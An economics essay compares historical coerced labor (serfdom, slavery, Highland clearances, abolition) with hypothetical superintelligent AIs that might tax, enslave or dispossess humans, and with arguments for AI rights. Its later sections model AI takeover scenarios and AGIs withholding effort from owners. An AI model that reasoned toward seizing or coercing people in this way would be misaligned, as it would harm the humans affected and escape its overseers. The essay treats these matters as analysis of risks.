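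Highland landlords cleared land by evicting their tenants, not by killing them, which would have been harder. An eviction notice cost little, Canada was taking settlers, and killing a tenant was murder under British law. Trouble and embarrassment were the main limits on what landlords did. In 1792 small tenants in Ross-shire rose up and demanded that the spread of sheep farming be reversed. The authorities suppressed the rising, but it may have delayed sheep farming on the neighboring Sutherland estate. Richards finds that a few landlords gave up their plans because tenants resisted or threatened to.

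Newspapers also made evictions riskier for landlords. Between 1814 and 1820 the *Military Register*, a London paper for former soldiers, campaigned against Highland landlords, who feared that it would stir up resistance or bring Parliament into their affairs. By the 1840s *The Times* and the *Scotsman* were sending reporters to the Highlands. After about 1855 few landlords would risk the publicity of a mass eviction, although no law yet stopped them. Crofters organized a revolt in the late 1870s and the 1880s, and a royal commission heard their evidence. In 1886, decades after the sheep farms were established, Parliament gave crofters security of tenure and set up a body to fix fair rents.

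These protections depended on people outside the Highlands who had power over the landlords and could be made to care. Native people in settler colonies had a harder time finding such allies, because the voters and jurors were usually settlers. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. In 1838 federal troops began driving out about 16,000 Cherokee, of whom perhaps 4,000 died. Settlers took over the land and farmed it partly with slaves.

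Courts sometimes punished the killing of Aboriginal people. In 1838 stockmen murdered at least 28 people at Myall Creek in New South Wales, and the colony hanged seven of the killers after a first jury had acquitted them. The hangings outraged many settlers. Killings on the frontier continued for decades, but the killers took more care to hide them.

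## The conditions that decided between paying, coercing and removing people

Highland landlords wanted to keep their tenants in 1800, but by 1825 they wanted to remove them, mainly because the price of kelp had fallen. Circumstances explain much of what powerful people did in the other cases too. The table compares eleven cases, and some entries are rough judgments.

| Case | Were workers scarce? | Workers' alternatives | Was work easy to supervise? | Who controlled the law | Land's worth without its people | Outcome |
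|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1649–1861 | Yes | Open land, closed by law | Partly | Tsar and landlords | Low | Serfdom |
| Western Europe after the plague | Yes | Vacant farms, towns | Partly | Nobody able to stop movement | Mostly low | Serfdom declined |
| Bohemia, 1757 | In some villages | Few, weak towns | Yes, if unskilled | Landlords, with the crown's help | Low | Forced labor, with pay for skilled tasks |
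| American South, 1860 | Yes | Risky escape | Yes, in gangs | Slaveholders | Low | Slavery |
| Roman vineyards and businesses | Unclear | Few | No | Slaveholders | Low | Slavery with rewards |
| Soviet camps | In remote regions | Almost none | Yes, for digging and logging | The state | Low until mined or logged | Forced labor, later with wages |
| Britain before 1875 | In booms | Rival employers | Varied | Employers and their allies | Not at issue | Wages, with prison for leaving |
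| British Caribbean after 1838 | Yes | Small farms | Yes | Planters | Low | Wages, with land closed off |
| Highlands, about 1800 | Yes, for kelp | Emigration | Yes | Landlords | Rising | People moved to the coast and kept |
| Highlands after 1820 | No | Emigration | Not at issue | Landlords | High | Eviction |
| British settler colonies | Yes | Their own land and kin | No | Settlers | High | Removal, with imported workers |

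### Rules that recur and cases that break them

Wherever coercion lasted, the masters controlled the law or had help from people who did. Lords in western Europe tried to bring serfdom back after the Black Death, and Lagerlöf (2006), in *Slavery and other property rights*, attributes their failure to the lack of a central authority that could control where peasants went. But control of the law does not determine how the powerful will use it. Highland landlords had the law on their side throughout, and used it first to keep people on their estates and then to evict them.

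Scarcity made workers more valuable to hold, but it did not always lead to force, as western Europe shows. *Contagious coercion* (Raster 2023) tests the effect of labor scarcity in the Baltics, where plagues in 1605–6, 1657 and 1710–12 killed far more people in some places than in others. The death toll was unrelated to many earlier local characteristics, so comparing places is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of losing workers. Thousands of serf labor contracts from Estonia show that landlords demanded substantially more work where labor had become scarcer. The effect was stronger where peasants had few alternatives and landlords faced less competition for workers. This supports Acemoglu and Wolitzky's explanation of why eastern and western Europe diverged, although Raster considers his evidence on the west only suggestive.

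Masters tended to use force for simple work and rewards for work that needed care. Employers in Victorian Britain prosecuted skilled potters and metalworkers, but mostly for quitting before their contracts ended, and they still paid wages to those who stayed. Force was less useful for getting effort out of workers who were hard to supervise, but employers could still prosecute them for quitting.

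Landlords and settlers removed people when the land was worth more without them, and their work was cheap to replace or no longer needed. Arran is a partial exception, since its landlord cleared tenants despite having little interest in sheep.

### A yearly calculation

These conditions can be put into a simple calculation of what an owner gains each year from one worker and the land that worker uses:

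- Hiring yields *Q<sub>f</sub>* − *w*, the output of a free worker minus the wage.
- Coercing yields *Q<sub>c</sub>* − *s* − *e*, the output of a coerced worker minus subsistence and the enforcement cost.
- Removing yields *R* − *k*, the land's worth without its people minus the cost of removing them.

The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from the historical cases. The cost of removal is usually paid once, so *k* is that cost spread over the years.

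| | Field labor | Skilled work | Sheep country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free output, *Q<sub>f</sub>* | 100 | 200 | 45 |
| Wage, *w* | 95 | 150 | 40 |
| Coerced output, *Q<sub>c</sub>* | 80 | 90 | 42 |
| Subsistence, *s* | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Enforcement cost, *e* | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Land without people, *R* | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Cost of removal, *k* | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| **Gain from hiring** | 5 | **50** | 5 |
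| **Gain from coercing** | **25** | 35 | −13 |
| **Gain from removing** | −10 | −10 | **20** |

A free field worker produces 25 percent more than a coerced one, but the owner pays out almost all of the free worker's output in wages. Using force gains the owner 20 and cuts the worker's pay by 55. The difference of 35 is lost through lower output and spending on enforcement. The owner does better by hiring only if the wage falls below 75 or enforcement costs more than 35.

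In skilled work, coercion saves the owner 110 in pay but loses him 110 in output, so hiring is better if he has to spend anything on enforcement, such as guards.

In sheep country a tenant produces barely enough to live on. Coercing tenants would leave the landlord 2 before paying for guards. Free tenants work willingly and produce the most, but they earn him less than sheep do. If tenants can produce more than 60 at the same wage, perhaps from kelp, he earns more by keeping them. He also keeps them if removing them costs more than 25, so resistance, hostile newspapers and courts could protect people whose work had little value by raising that cost.

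An owner can also combine these choices, as Caribbean planters did. If closing off free land cuts the field wage to 60, hiring yields 40, minus the cost of guarding that land, while coercion yields 25. If a settler can import a worker to replace the people he drives out, *R* includes the profit from that worker.

### Why slavery paid best at middling population density

This calculation takes the wage as given, but wages depend partly on how crowded the land is. Unlike Domar's theory, a model that allows for this can also explain why slavery was rare in the most sparsely populated societies, such as those of most hunter-gatherers.

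In Lagerlöf's model, a society's leaders have three choices. They can share the harvest equally with everyone else. They can instead join with outside allies to seize the land, and then either hire free workers or enslave them. Slaves need guards, who produce no food but still have to eat. The gain to each member of the ruling group is:

- equal sharing: (*A*/*P*)<sup>*α*</sup>
- free labor: *αA*<sup>*α*</sup>*P*<sup>1−*α*</sup>
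- slavery: *A*<sup>*α*</sup>[*P*/(1 + *γ*)]<sup>1−*α*</sup> − *cP*

Here *A* is the amount of land, adjusted for productivity, and *P* is the number of people per member of the ruling group. *α* is the landowners' share of output under free labor, *γ* is the number of guards per working slave, and *c* is subsistence. The formula for free labor applies as long as the wage covers subsistence.

Suppose *A* is 100, *α* is one half, *c* is 1 and *γ* is 0.44, so that about three people in ten are guards.

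| People per ruler | Free wage | Equal sharing | Free labor | Slavery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | **10.0** | 5.0 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 5.0 | 10.0 | **12.7** |
| 9 | 1.67 | 3.3 | 15.0 | **16.0** |
| 16 | 1.25 | 2.5 | **20.0** | 17.3 |

With four people per ruler, a free worker earns 2.5 and a slave needs only 1, so enslaving all four saves 6. Moving some of them from the fields to guard duty reduces the harvest by 3.3, which leaves the ruler 2.7 better off. With sixteen people, the wage falls to 1.25, so slavery saves only 4 while reducing the harvest by 6.7. The ruler then profits more by freeing the workers and hiring them.

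When there is only one person per ruler, each worker produces so much that using any of them as guards gives up a lot of output, and there is little rent or surplus for the ruling group to divide. Equal sharing is the best option in this example only below about 1.4 people per ruler. The result for empty country therefore holds only if the ruling group is large compared with the population it would live off.

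Free labor in this model doesn't guarantee that everyone survives. Above 25 people per ruler, an extra worker would produce less than the 1 unit he needs to live, so landowners hire only 25 per ruler at a subsistence wage, and the rest starve.

In anthropologists' records, slavery was most common among societies that farmed with metal tools but without plows, and less common among both hunter-gatherers and plow farmers. This fits the broad pattern and Fenske's findings on population density.

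Evidence from particular regions is weaker. Lagerlöf (2002), in *The Roads To and From Serfdom*, found that slaves made up a larger share of the population in thinly populated Portuguese provinces around 1530, but the relationship was not statistically significant and rested on only six provinces. He also found that the Caribbean islands, which had early on been over ten times as densely populated as the future United States, imported over nine times as many slaves. He emphasizes the climate, which suited valuable crops such as sugar. Early density is also a poor guide to how many workers planters could find, because the native population collapsed.

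The model's predictions don't fit two large events. In its basic version, better technology makes slavery more attractive, so industrial countries should have returned to it. Lagerlöf avoids this prediction by assuming, following Fenoaltea, that industrial work makes slaves harder to guard. The model also suggests that serfdom should have returned to western Europe after the Black Death. He suggests that it didn't because there was no strong central authority, and perhaps also because the population didn't fall far enough. But by his figures, Europe's population in 1400 was about what it had been in 1200, when western lords still held many serfs.

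### Abolition as a test of incentives

If private profit alone determined whether slavery survived, it would have ended only where it had become unprofitable. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that this was roughly what happened in Britain. In his account, Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833 because the sugar colonies were in decline and producing too much.

Evidence on trade contradicts him about 1807. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, report that British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and that British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–6. Both shares were rising. Britain also had fertile unused land in Trinidad and Guiana, where planters could have used more slaves.

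Abolition was expensive for Britain. By 1850 its share of world sugar had dropped to 15 percent. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign against the slave trade cost about 1.8 percent of national income a year for sixty years, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it, mainly from disease. Less than a tenth of the financial cost was spending on patrols, diplomacy and compensation. Most of the rest was lost business, which is harder to estimate because it depends on how trade would have grown without abolition. The direct costs were still large. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) puts the £20 million that Parliament paid slaveholders at about 5 percent of a year's GDP.

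The politics also suggest motives beyond profit. The historian David Brion Davis reports in The New York Review of Books that almost 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation in 1833. The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied parliamentary votes on whether to end the naval patrols and found, according to Marginal Revolution, that ideology was the main reason for supporting the patrols. Kaufmann and Pape think concern for Africans was only part of the motive. They emphasize Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England), who saw the slave trade as one of many corruptions in English life and whose support mainstream politicians sometimes needed.

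Material interests still affected what was possible. Wright (2020) argues that Williams was right on one point, that British industry no longer depended on slavery after 1815 because it had found other markets. That made abolition easier to afford, but doesn't explain why Britain chose to pay for it. Blackburn gives a strategic explanation in *Gunboat Abolitionism*. By 1807 the victory at Trafalgar had removed the threat of invasion, and British politicians, who expected the United States to stop importing slaves, did not want it to get the moral credit.

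The cost calculation only partly explains how revolt affected slavery. Rebellion made slavery more expensive to enforce, and in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, the rebels defeated Napoleon's attempt to restore it. But Blackburn writes that the same revolt helped to stall reform in Britain for a time, so a revolt could raise slaveholders' costs and still delay reform elsewhere.

Racial hierarchy helped determine whom masters could enslave. Several respected British writers, including the philosopher George Berkeley, had proposed enslaving beggars at home. Wages and guard costs alone can't explain why Britain never built a plantation economy on enslaved English people but for generations accepted one built on enslaved Africans.

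The historian Mikhail Pokrovskii thought the tsar freed Russia's serfs because serfdom was no longer profitable for their masters. Domar and Machina (1989) tested this explanation in *On the profitability of Russian serfdom* and found support for it only in Lithuania.

Incentives explain masters' choices under a given law better than they explain changes in the law. Slaveholders as a group did not voluntarily give up profitable slavery in Britain's colonies or the American South. Parliament abolished slavery in the colonies under pressure from people who mostly owned no slaves, and it compensated the slaveholders. After the law changed, British businesses still pursued profit where they could. Davis notes that British capital, credit and insurance helped finance the illegal slave trade while the navy was trying to stop it. By 1850 Britain was also importing cheap sugar grown by slaves in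 Cuba and Brazil.

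## Whether an AI that wants human work would pay for it

The argument for trade is strongest if an ASI still wants what people produce. Thompson models an ASI that gives human welfare no weight and wants, for example, to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which people own, and can either buy it at the market price or take it. Thompson considers four situations and finds a reason in each for the ASI not to take everything, but the ASI pays in only two of them.

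| Situation | What holds the ASI back | What it does if this works |
|---|---|---|
| People can punish it | Punishment would leave it worse off than buying | Buys at the market price |
| Rival ASIs control other areas | People can move to a rival | Takes part of the output each year |
| One ASI controls everything | Seizing everything reduces later output | Takes part of the output each year |
| The ASI has only one chance to take | People produce only enough to live on | Pays in advance |

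### Punishment and competition

A threat to punish an ASI works only if people would carry it out. Suppose a theft of zinc costs them 50. If they can recover the zinc and fine the ASI or cut its electricity at a cost of 30, they will do so, and an ASI that expects this buys the zinc. If punishment costs them 70, they are better off tolerating the theft, so the ASI steals. Thompson concludes that people may sensibly tolerate some theft by an ASI, as societies tolerate some crime. But an ASI that human governments can punish is much weaker than the kind most people worry about.

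Suppose no government can punish the ASI, but several equally strong ASIs each control an area. If the local ASI takes everything, people move part of their zinc production to a rival's area, and the local ASI loses that future output. It may do better to "skim", taking little enough each year that people stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". People lose less, but they still receive nothing for the zinc it takes.

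This protection works only if some rival takes less, perhaps because it wants little zinc or is kinder, and if the rivals don't agree to send people back. Russian landlords competed for peasants in much the same way until the tsars bound the peasants to the estates. A few ASIs might reach such an agreement more easily than thousands of landlords did.

### Why a monopolist would tax people

If one ASI controls everything, people have nowhere else to go. But if it takes everything they make, they have no reason to make more than they need. The ASI therefore has what the economist Mancur Olson called an "encompassing interest" in their output. It can take a yearly tax and leave people enough to make further work worthwhile.

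Whether it does this depends on its discount factor, *δ*, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much next year's gain counts today. Let *S* be what the ASI gets by seizing everything now, *s* what it can take in each later year from people who have stopped trying, and *T* the yearly tax. Taxing is at least as good as seizing if

*T* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs* / (1 − *δ*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* and rearranging gives Thompson's condition:

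*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

If *S* is 100, *T* is 20 and *s* is 5, then *δ* must be at least 80/95, or about 0.84.

| Discount factor | Value of taxing every year | Value of seizing everything | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100 | 120 | Seize |
| 0.90 | 200 | 145 | Tax |
| 0.95 | 400 | 195 | Tax |

Thompson expects an ASI to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But its patience also depends on what it could earn by investing the zinc now. In the example, seizing everything brings in 80 more this year and 15 less in every later year. If the ASI could invest the extra 80 at a return of more than about 19 percent a year, it would gain by seizing, however long it expected to exist. An ASI that thought it had a one-in-five chance each year of losing control to a rival would also gain by seizing, because its discount factor would be at most 0.8.

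Thompson applies the same condition to AIs built to care only about the near future. Some safety researchers want to build such AIs because they should have less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. Thompson warns that if one of them became powerful anyway, its impatience would make it more likely to seize everything.

The monopolist ASI does not pay people, however patient it is. Its patience affects only how much it takes. Thompson writes that "The ASI never trades." Suppose buying zinc at the market price would leave it with a gain of 10 a year, while taxing the same people would bring in 20 a year. The tax is then better at any discount factor.

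Thompson also considers whether an ASI might enslave people, and argues that it would become a "rational slave-owner". It would provide food, healthcare and education if they increased what it could extract over the long run, and avoid torture where it reduced output. Thompson thinks this would protect people from gratuitous cruelty. American slaveholders had a similar reason to protect the people they owned, but most of the harm that economists have measured in American slavery came from overwork, which was profitable.

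An ASI might gain by limiting its own power. Thompson suggests that it could commit to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, so that people would produce more. Russian landlords could have gained in the same way by fixing their serfs' dues, but most could not make the promise believable. An ASI that nobody can punish would have the same problem. It might earn people's trust by keeping its promise for years, if it valued their later output more than what it could gain by breaking the promise.

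### Payment in advance

The last ASI Thompson considers has only one chance to take from people, so it has no interest in their future output. People know it will steal any surplus, so they produce only enough to live on. The ASI can take the little they have, ignore them and do something else, or pay them in advance to produce more. If ignoring them is worth 24 and the zinc it could buy from them is worth 30, it pays in advance when its discount factor for the wait is at least 24/30, or 0.8. Thompson adapts this from the economist Peter Leeson's model of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

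Thompson ranks this as the worst of the four situations for people. But under the model's payoffs, a reasonably patient ASI buys people's zinc here, which is better for them than the monopolist's tax.

The result depends on the assumption that the ASI can steal, trade or leave, but cannot threaten to hurt people who stop working. Enslaved cotton pickers and camp prisoners also had reason to produce as little as possible, but their masters punished low output with whippings and smaller rations. Bandits who raid a village and move on may be unable to supervise the harvest. An ASI strong enough to defeat every government could probably supervise human work, and withholding output would then protect people only to the extent that they could bear the punishment.

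### The same history with AIs as the workers

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein use the history of forced labor to argue for the rights of AIs. Their essay, Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do. Under present law, companies will own AGIs, keep everything they earn and delete any that refuse to work. Salib and Goldstein call this unfree labor and expect it to do damage in four ways:

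- **Effort.** An AGI with goals of its own gains nothing from working harder if its owner takes the proceeds, so it will do as little as it can.
- **Innovation.** The owner also takes any discovery, and owners may resist inventions that threaten their position, as some American slaveholders resisted labor-saving technology.
- **Allocation.** OpenAI is unlikely to let its best model work for its competitor Anthropic, even if the model would be more useful there. Unpaid AGIs also don't see the wages that would tell them where their work is worth most.
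- **Legal accountability.** An AGI that cannot own property or sign contracts cannot make binding promises or pay for harm it causes.

Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They report that East German energy workers were less than half as productive as West German ones, but the two countries also differed in equipment, prices and ownership. They also report that private plots covering about 3 percent of the Soviet Union's sown land produced 40 to 60 percent of its food. This comparison is better because many of the same people also worked on the collective fields. But families used their plots mainly for vegetables, milk and meat, which yield more per acre than grain, and they fed some of their animals from the collective's supplies.

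Salib and Goldstein concede that unfree labor was often "immensely profitable" for the people who controlled it. They see this as part of the problem, because a small group that profits from forced labor will defend it while everyone else bears the cost. They therefore address their argument to lawmakers, who can consider the whole economy, and it gives an individual owner little reason to free anyone.

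Unlike a slaveholder, a single ASI that owned the whole economy would itself bear the losses from slower growth. Salib and Goldstein imagine that freed AIs eventually consume half of all resources, and argue that faster growth eventually makes up for this. The same reasoning can apply to an ASI deciding whether to free people. Suppose output grows by 3 percent a year if people are captive and the ASI takes everything, and by 5 percent if they are free and keep half. After about 36 years, the ASI's half is larger than the whole would have been if people were captive. The ASI would free people if its annual discount factor was above about 0.93.

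This may be the best selfish reason for an ASI to let people own things, but it only works if human freedom has a large effect on growth. Even then, the ASI wouldn't have to pay for anything. Salib and Goldstein suggest compensating AI companies with a share of what freed AIs earn. If an ASI took a similar share of what people earn, it would be collecting Thompson's tax.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that rights to property, contracts and compensation for harm would give AIs and people a reason not to attack each other. In their model, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets a payoff of 5,000 and the game ends. Trade brings each side only 3 a round but can continue indefinitely, so after 1,667 rounds each side has gained more than it would have from attacking.

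This simple version leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would generally just mean that more rounds were needed, but that is true only if the player is very patient. With a discount factor of *δ* per round, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. If a round lasts a day, this is a yearly discount factor of about 0.80, close to the one in the tax example. If a round lasts a year, the player must discount payoffs by less than 0.06% a year.

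The players in this model can attack or trade, but neither can subdue the other and force it to work. Forced labor was often the most profitable choice for a planter or a camp official.

### How cheap monitoring affects the choice

Salib and Goldstein consider whether an owner could make AGIs work hard by watching them closely and threatening them. They doubt it, partly because AGIs are harder and more expensive to monitor and punish than humans. This comparison suggests that people working under an ASI would be easier to coerce than AGIs.

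Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model implies that cheap monitoring can make coercion more profitable. In the earlier example of guns and wages, the employer could not see how hard the worker tried, so he had to reward good harvests and, once he had guns, punish bad ones.

If the employer can see the worker's effort, he pays her for working hard. Without guns, he must pay her 30 a year to cover her best alternative (20) and the strain of the work (10). If he has guns and can threaten her with harm equivalent to losing 8 if she refuses, he only has to pay 22.

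| | Effort hidden | Effort visible |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's profit without guns | 45 | 45 |
| Employer's profit with guns | 49 | 51 |
| Worker's average gain without guns | 20 | 20 |
| Worker's average gain with guns | 12 | 12 |
| Average harm from punishment, with guns | 2 | 0 |

An employer who can monitor the worker no longer needs to beat her to get hard work, so the beatings stop. But his guns are now worth 6 to him instead of 4, because the threat lowers her pay every year instead of only after good harvests. An ASI with cheap sensors might therefore hurt people less often but have more reason to coerce them.

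Monitoring can also change the outcome for skilled work. In an earlier example, hiring a skilled worker earned the owner 50 and coercion only 35. If monitoring cuts the cost of guarding a worker from 15 to 5, coercion earns 45, and it earns more than hiring once the coerced worker's output rises from 90 to more than 95. The owner therefore has to recover only about 5 of the 110 units of output lost through force, but would have to recover more if the same monitoring also raised hired workers' output.

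### What monitored workplaces show

Many employers already use software to do part of this. In an employer survey that the OECD published in 2025, 90 percent of American managers said their firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The share averaged 79 percent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain and was 40 percent in Japan. The survey defined these tools broadly, and many don't use AI. They can track work speed, location, fatigue and the tone of calls. CEC European Managers' *Supervisors or System Stewards?* (2026) reports that 75 percent of workers in a survey by two European Union agencies said their employer constantly tracked their time.

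EPRS (2025), a study for the European Parliament, finds that most current tools assist human managers rather than replace them, but often make work more intense. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) reports that algorithms in Amazon's warehouses calculate each worker's productivity and pace in real time, and cites earlier findings that such monitoring is especially effective on people who are not used to stable employment and have few other job options. Chwe's theory of why employers whipped some workers and not others would predict this, since those people have the most to lose by quitting.

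But more intense work isn't necessarily better work. The psychologist Cornelius König reviewed research on employee monitoring in 2025 and found little evidence that electronic surveillance improved performance, Scientific American reports. Employers keep buying it, and the magazine expects the market to exceed $4 billion in 2026.

König's finding is good evidence that monitoring alone doesn't make people productive, but it is weaker evidence about monitoring by an ASI. Today's software often counts keystrokes or minutes away from a desk, which are poor measures of useful work, while an ASI could examine the work itself. Also, the employers in these studies can usually do nothing worse than fire someone, so the research doesn't test monitoring backed by force.

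Workers might also accept lower pay from an AI manager. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 382 players of the video game Minecraft tried to make an iron pickaxe in three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated the player as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the player earned 0, 20 or 50 cents respectively.

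| Manager | Average pay per round | Effect on players' sense of fairness and motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | Basis for comparison |
| AI using rules that people had defined | 18 cents | No clear drop in either |
| AI trained on people's ratings of game videos | 11 cents | Both fell |

Players felt unfairly treated when a human manager rated them lower than they had rated themselves. This reaction was much weaker under the rule-based AI, perhaps because people don't take a machine's judgment as an insult. Dong and colleagues warn of "silent exploitation". Results with the harsher AI show that the effect has limits, but that AI also judged players differently, so the size of the pay cut may not be the whole explanation.

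The experiment lasted about 40 minutes, and the players could not talk to one another or look for a better-paid job, so it is weak evidence of how long people would accept low pay from an AI. If the effect did last, a selfish AI would have a reason to hire people instead of forcing them, because willing workers would cost less. These workers would be worse off than under a human employer, but they could still leave.

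### Care, skill, local knowledge and invention

One advantage of free labor is that free workers put in more effort than coerced ones, and this is the advantage an AI overseer could most easily remove. Cameras and scales that sent data directly to an ASI could prevent the kind of faked work and inflated reports found in the Soviet camps, and could replace many of the guards.

Monitoring would remove less of the advantage that pay has over threats in work that needs care. Fenoaltea thought threats tend to make such work worse. With cameras, an AI could check every cut on a vine and catch careless pruning the same day, while a Roman owner might have waited a year to find out. But if frightened people think less clearly, watching them more closely won't help and may frighten them more.

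An overseer can test what workers know but can't as easily find out what they could have learned. Workers who expect a new skill to bring heavier demands have a reason not to learn it. The ASI might avoid this problem by needing less skill from them. Some of the tools in the OECD survey already give workers task instructions, and a better system could guide someone through a repair step by step. The worker would then supply mainly effort, which masters have often obtained by force.

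Local knowledge is similar. A farmer may know which field floods and keep it to herself, but an AI could learn much of what she knows from sensors. Salib and Goldstein argue that coercion cannot gather the scattered information that prices convey. Their argument is strong when applied to companies that each see only part of an economy, but a single ASI could move people between jobs and compare the results. It would have more trouble learning which jobs people mind least, but that matters much less to an employer who can force people to work than to one who has to pay them.

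Invention and judgment are harder to supervise than anything else on this list. An overseer can see that a researcher is at her desk, but not whether she is withholding an idea. It cannot fairly punish her for missing an idea unless it knows the idea was within her reach, and by then it probably has the idea already. Good judgment can still lead to bad results, so an overseer that punishes bad results teaches people to avoid risks. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* summarizes older studies that link surveillance with worse problem solving and lower creativity. Those studies concern mild pressure, but their findings are consistent with this argument.

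Even so, captives can sometimes do work that requires rewards. In the late 1930s the Soviet government put arrested engineers into prison design bureaus, where they had better food and some hope of release. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and his team developed the Tu-2 bomber in one of them. Free engineers might have done better, but the bomber was useful. Roman masters likewise rewarded skilled slaves for years without freeing them.

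Invention is also the work a superintelligent AI would probably need people for least. Salib and Goldstein's own example is that an AI might pay people to maintain its servers. Maintenance is easier to check than research, because a machine either works or it doesn't. But a data center, like the Roman vineyard, is worth far more than the people who look after it, and a resentful technician could destroy much of its equipment in a few minutes. An AI would have good reason to keep that technician content, unless its monitoring could stop her before she did any damage.

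## Whether people would be safe from an AI that needs little human work

An AI that relied on a technician to keep its data center running would lose something if she left or died. It would not depend on most people in this way, and machines may eventually do the technician's job as well. But some economists argue that people would still have work to sell, however capable machines became. They usually base this on comparative advantage, a theory David Ricardo published in 1817.

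### What comparative advantage promises

A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make that good than another producer would. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wants an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, illustrates this with two countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either amount. Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

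Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Freedonia is faster at making both goods, but it still gains from trade because its lead is larger in buns.

The same reasoning applies to people and an AI. Suppose a robot can repair 100 machines in a day or spend the day on research. A person can repair 10 machines in a day, cannot do useful research, and needs 20 a day to live. Hiring her for a day frees a tenth of a robot's day for research, so the AI gains if her wage is below a tenth of what a robot's day of research is worth.

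| Value of a robot's day of research | Most the AI would pay her for a day | Left after living costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 200 | 180 |
| 500 | 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 10 | −10 |

In the last row she still has a comparative advantage in repairs, and the AI would still gain by paying her 9 a day, but she couldn't live on that. If the value of a robot's day falls as the AI builds more robots, the most the AI will pay her falls too. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the theory is about who should do which task to get the most output, not what anyone earns for it.

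The theory also assumes that both parties survive. Yudkowsky gives horses as a counterexample, since it isn't always profitable to feed a horse enough hay to keep it alive. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million in 1960.

In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) disputes the common claim that the strong have no reason to trade with the weak. She thinks people would find plenty of uses for ants if the two could communicate. People can talk to an AI, which makes trade possible, but the AI would still have to prefer trade to its alternatives.

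An AI could take what people have instead of trading for it. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* notes that nobody has to trade with people if they can force them to work or seize their resources. Another essay, *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, concludes that comparative advantage will lead an AI to trade with people if guarantees already protect them, but won't make them any safer without those guarantees.

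Thompson uses the theory more narrowly, to explain why an ASI would have human output to tax. The ASI might be better than people at producing zinc and still leave the job to them, because its processing power is worth more in engineering or research. The theory doesn't explain why the ASI would leave people their land if machines could use the land more profitably.

### How wages could fall below subsistence

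Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research organization Epoch AI, sets out how wages could fall that far. He defines AGI as technology that can replace people in every task, so building more AGIs amounts to adding workers. His argument uses a standard formula for output. With illustrative exponents, it is

*Y* = *A* *L*<sup>0.6</sup> *K*<sup>0.3</sup> *T*<sup>0.1</sup>

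*Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labor (people and AGIs together), *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *T* is land, which stands for anything essential that investment cannot increase. In a competitive market the wage equals labor's marginal product, 0.6*Y*/*L*. The table shows each quantity as a multiple of its starting value.

| Change | Output | Wage | Rent on land |
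|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the labor | 4.0 | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| Ten times the labor and capital | 7.9 | 0.79 | 7.9 |
| A thousand times the labor and capital | 501 | 0.50 | 501 |
| The same, with technology three times as good | 1,504 | 1.50 | 1,504 |

If AGIs multiply faster than factories, wages drop sharply. If capital keeps pace, wages still drop because each worker has less land, but they drop more slowly. Better technology can outweigh both effects, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years after AGI arrives.

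He doesn't expect this to last, because technology cannot improve forever. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, each additional AGI pushes wages down. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages stopped falling at human subsistence, because below it workers died and labor became scarcer. AGIs would remove that floor, since they could keep working at any wage that covered their energy and upkeep.

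Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. The formula can't produce these guesses because it doesn't predict how fast technology will improve.

### How economists reply

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about wages. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Fortune (2026) reports his view that much of what people do may never be important enough to automate, because the computing power would have better uses.

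In Restrepo's model, wages approach the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. Average wages are higher than before AGI, even though labor's share of total income falls toward zero. He and Barnett differ largely because long-run output in Restrepo's model grows in proportion to computing power and labor and isn't limited by scarce land.

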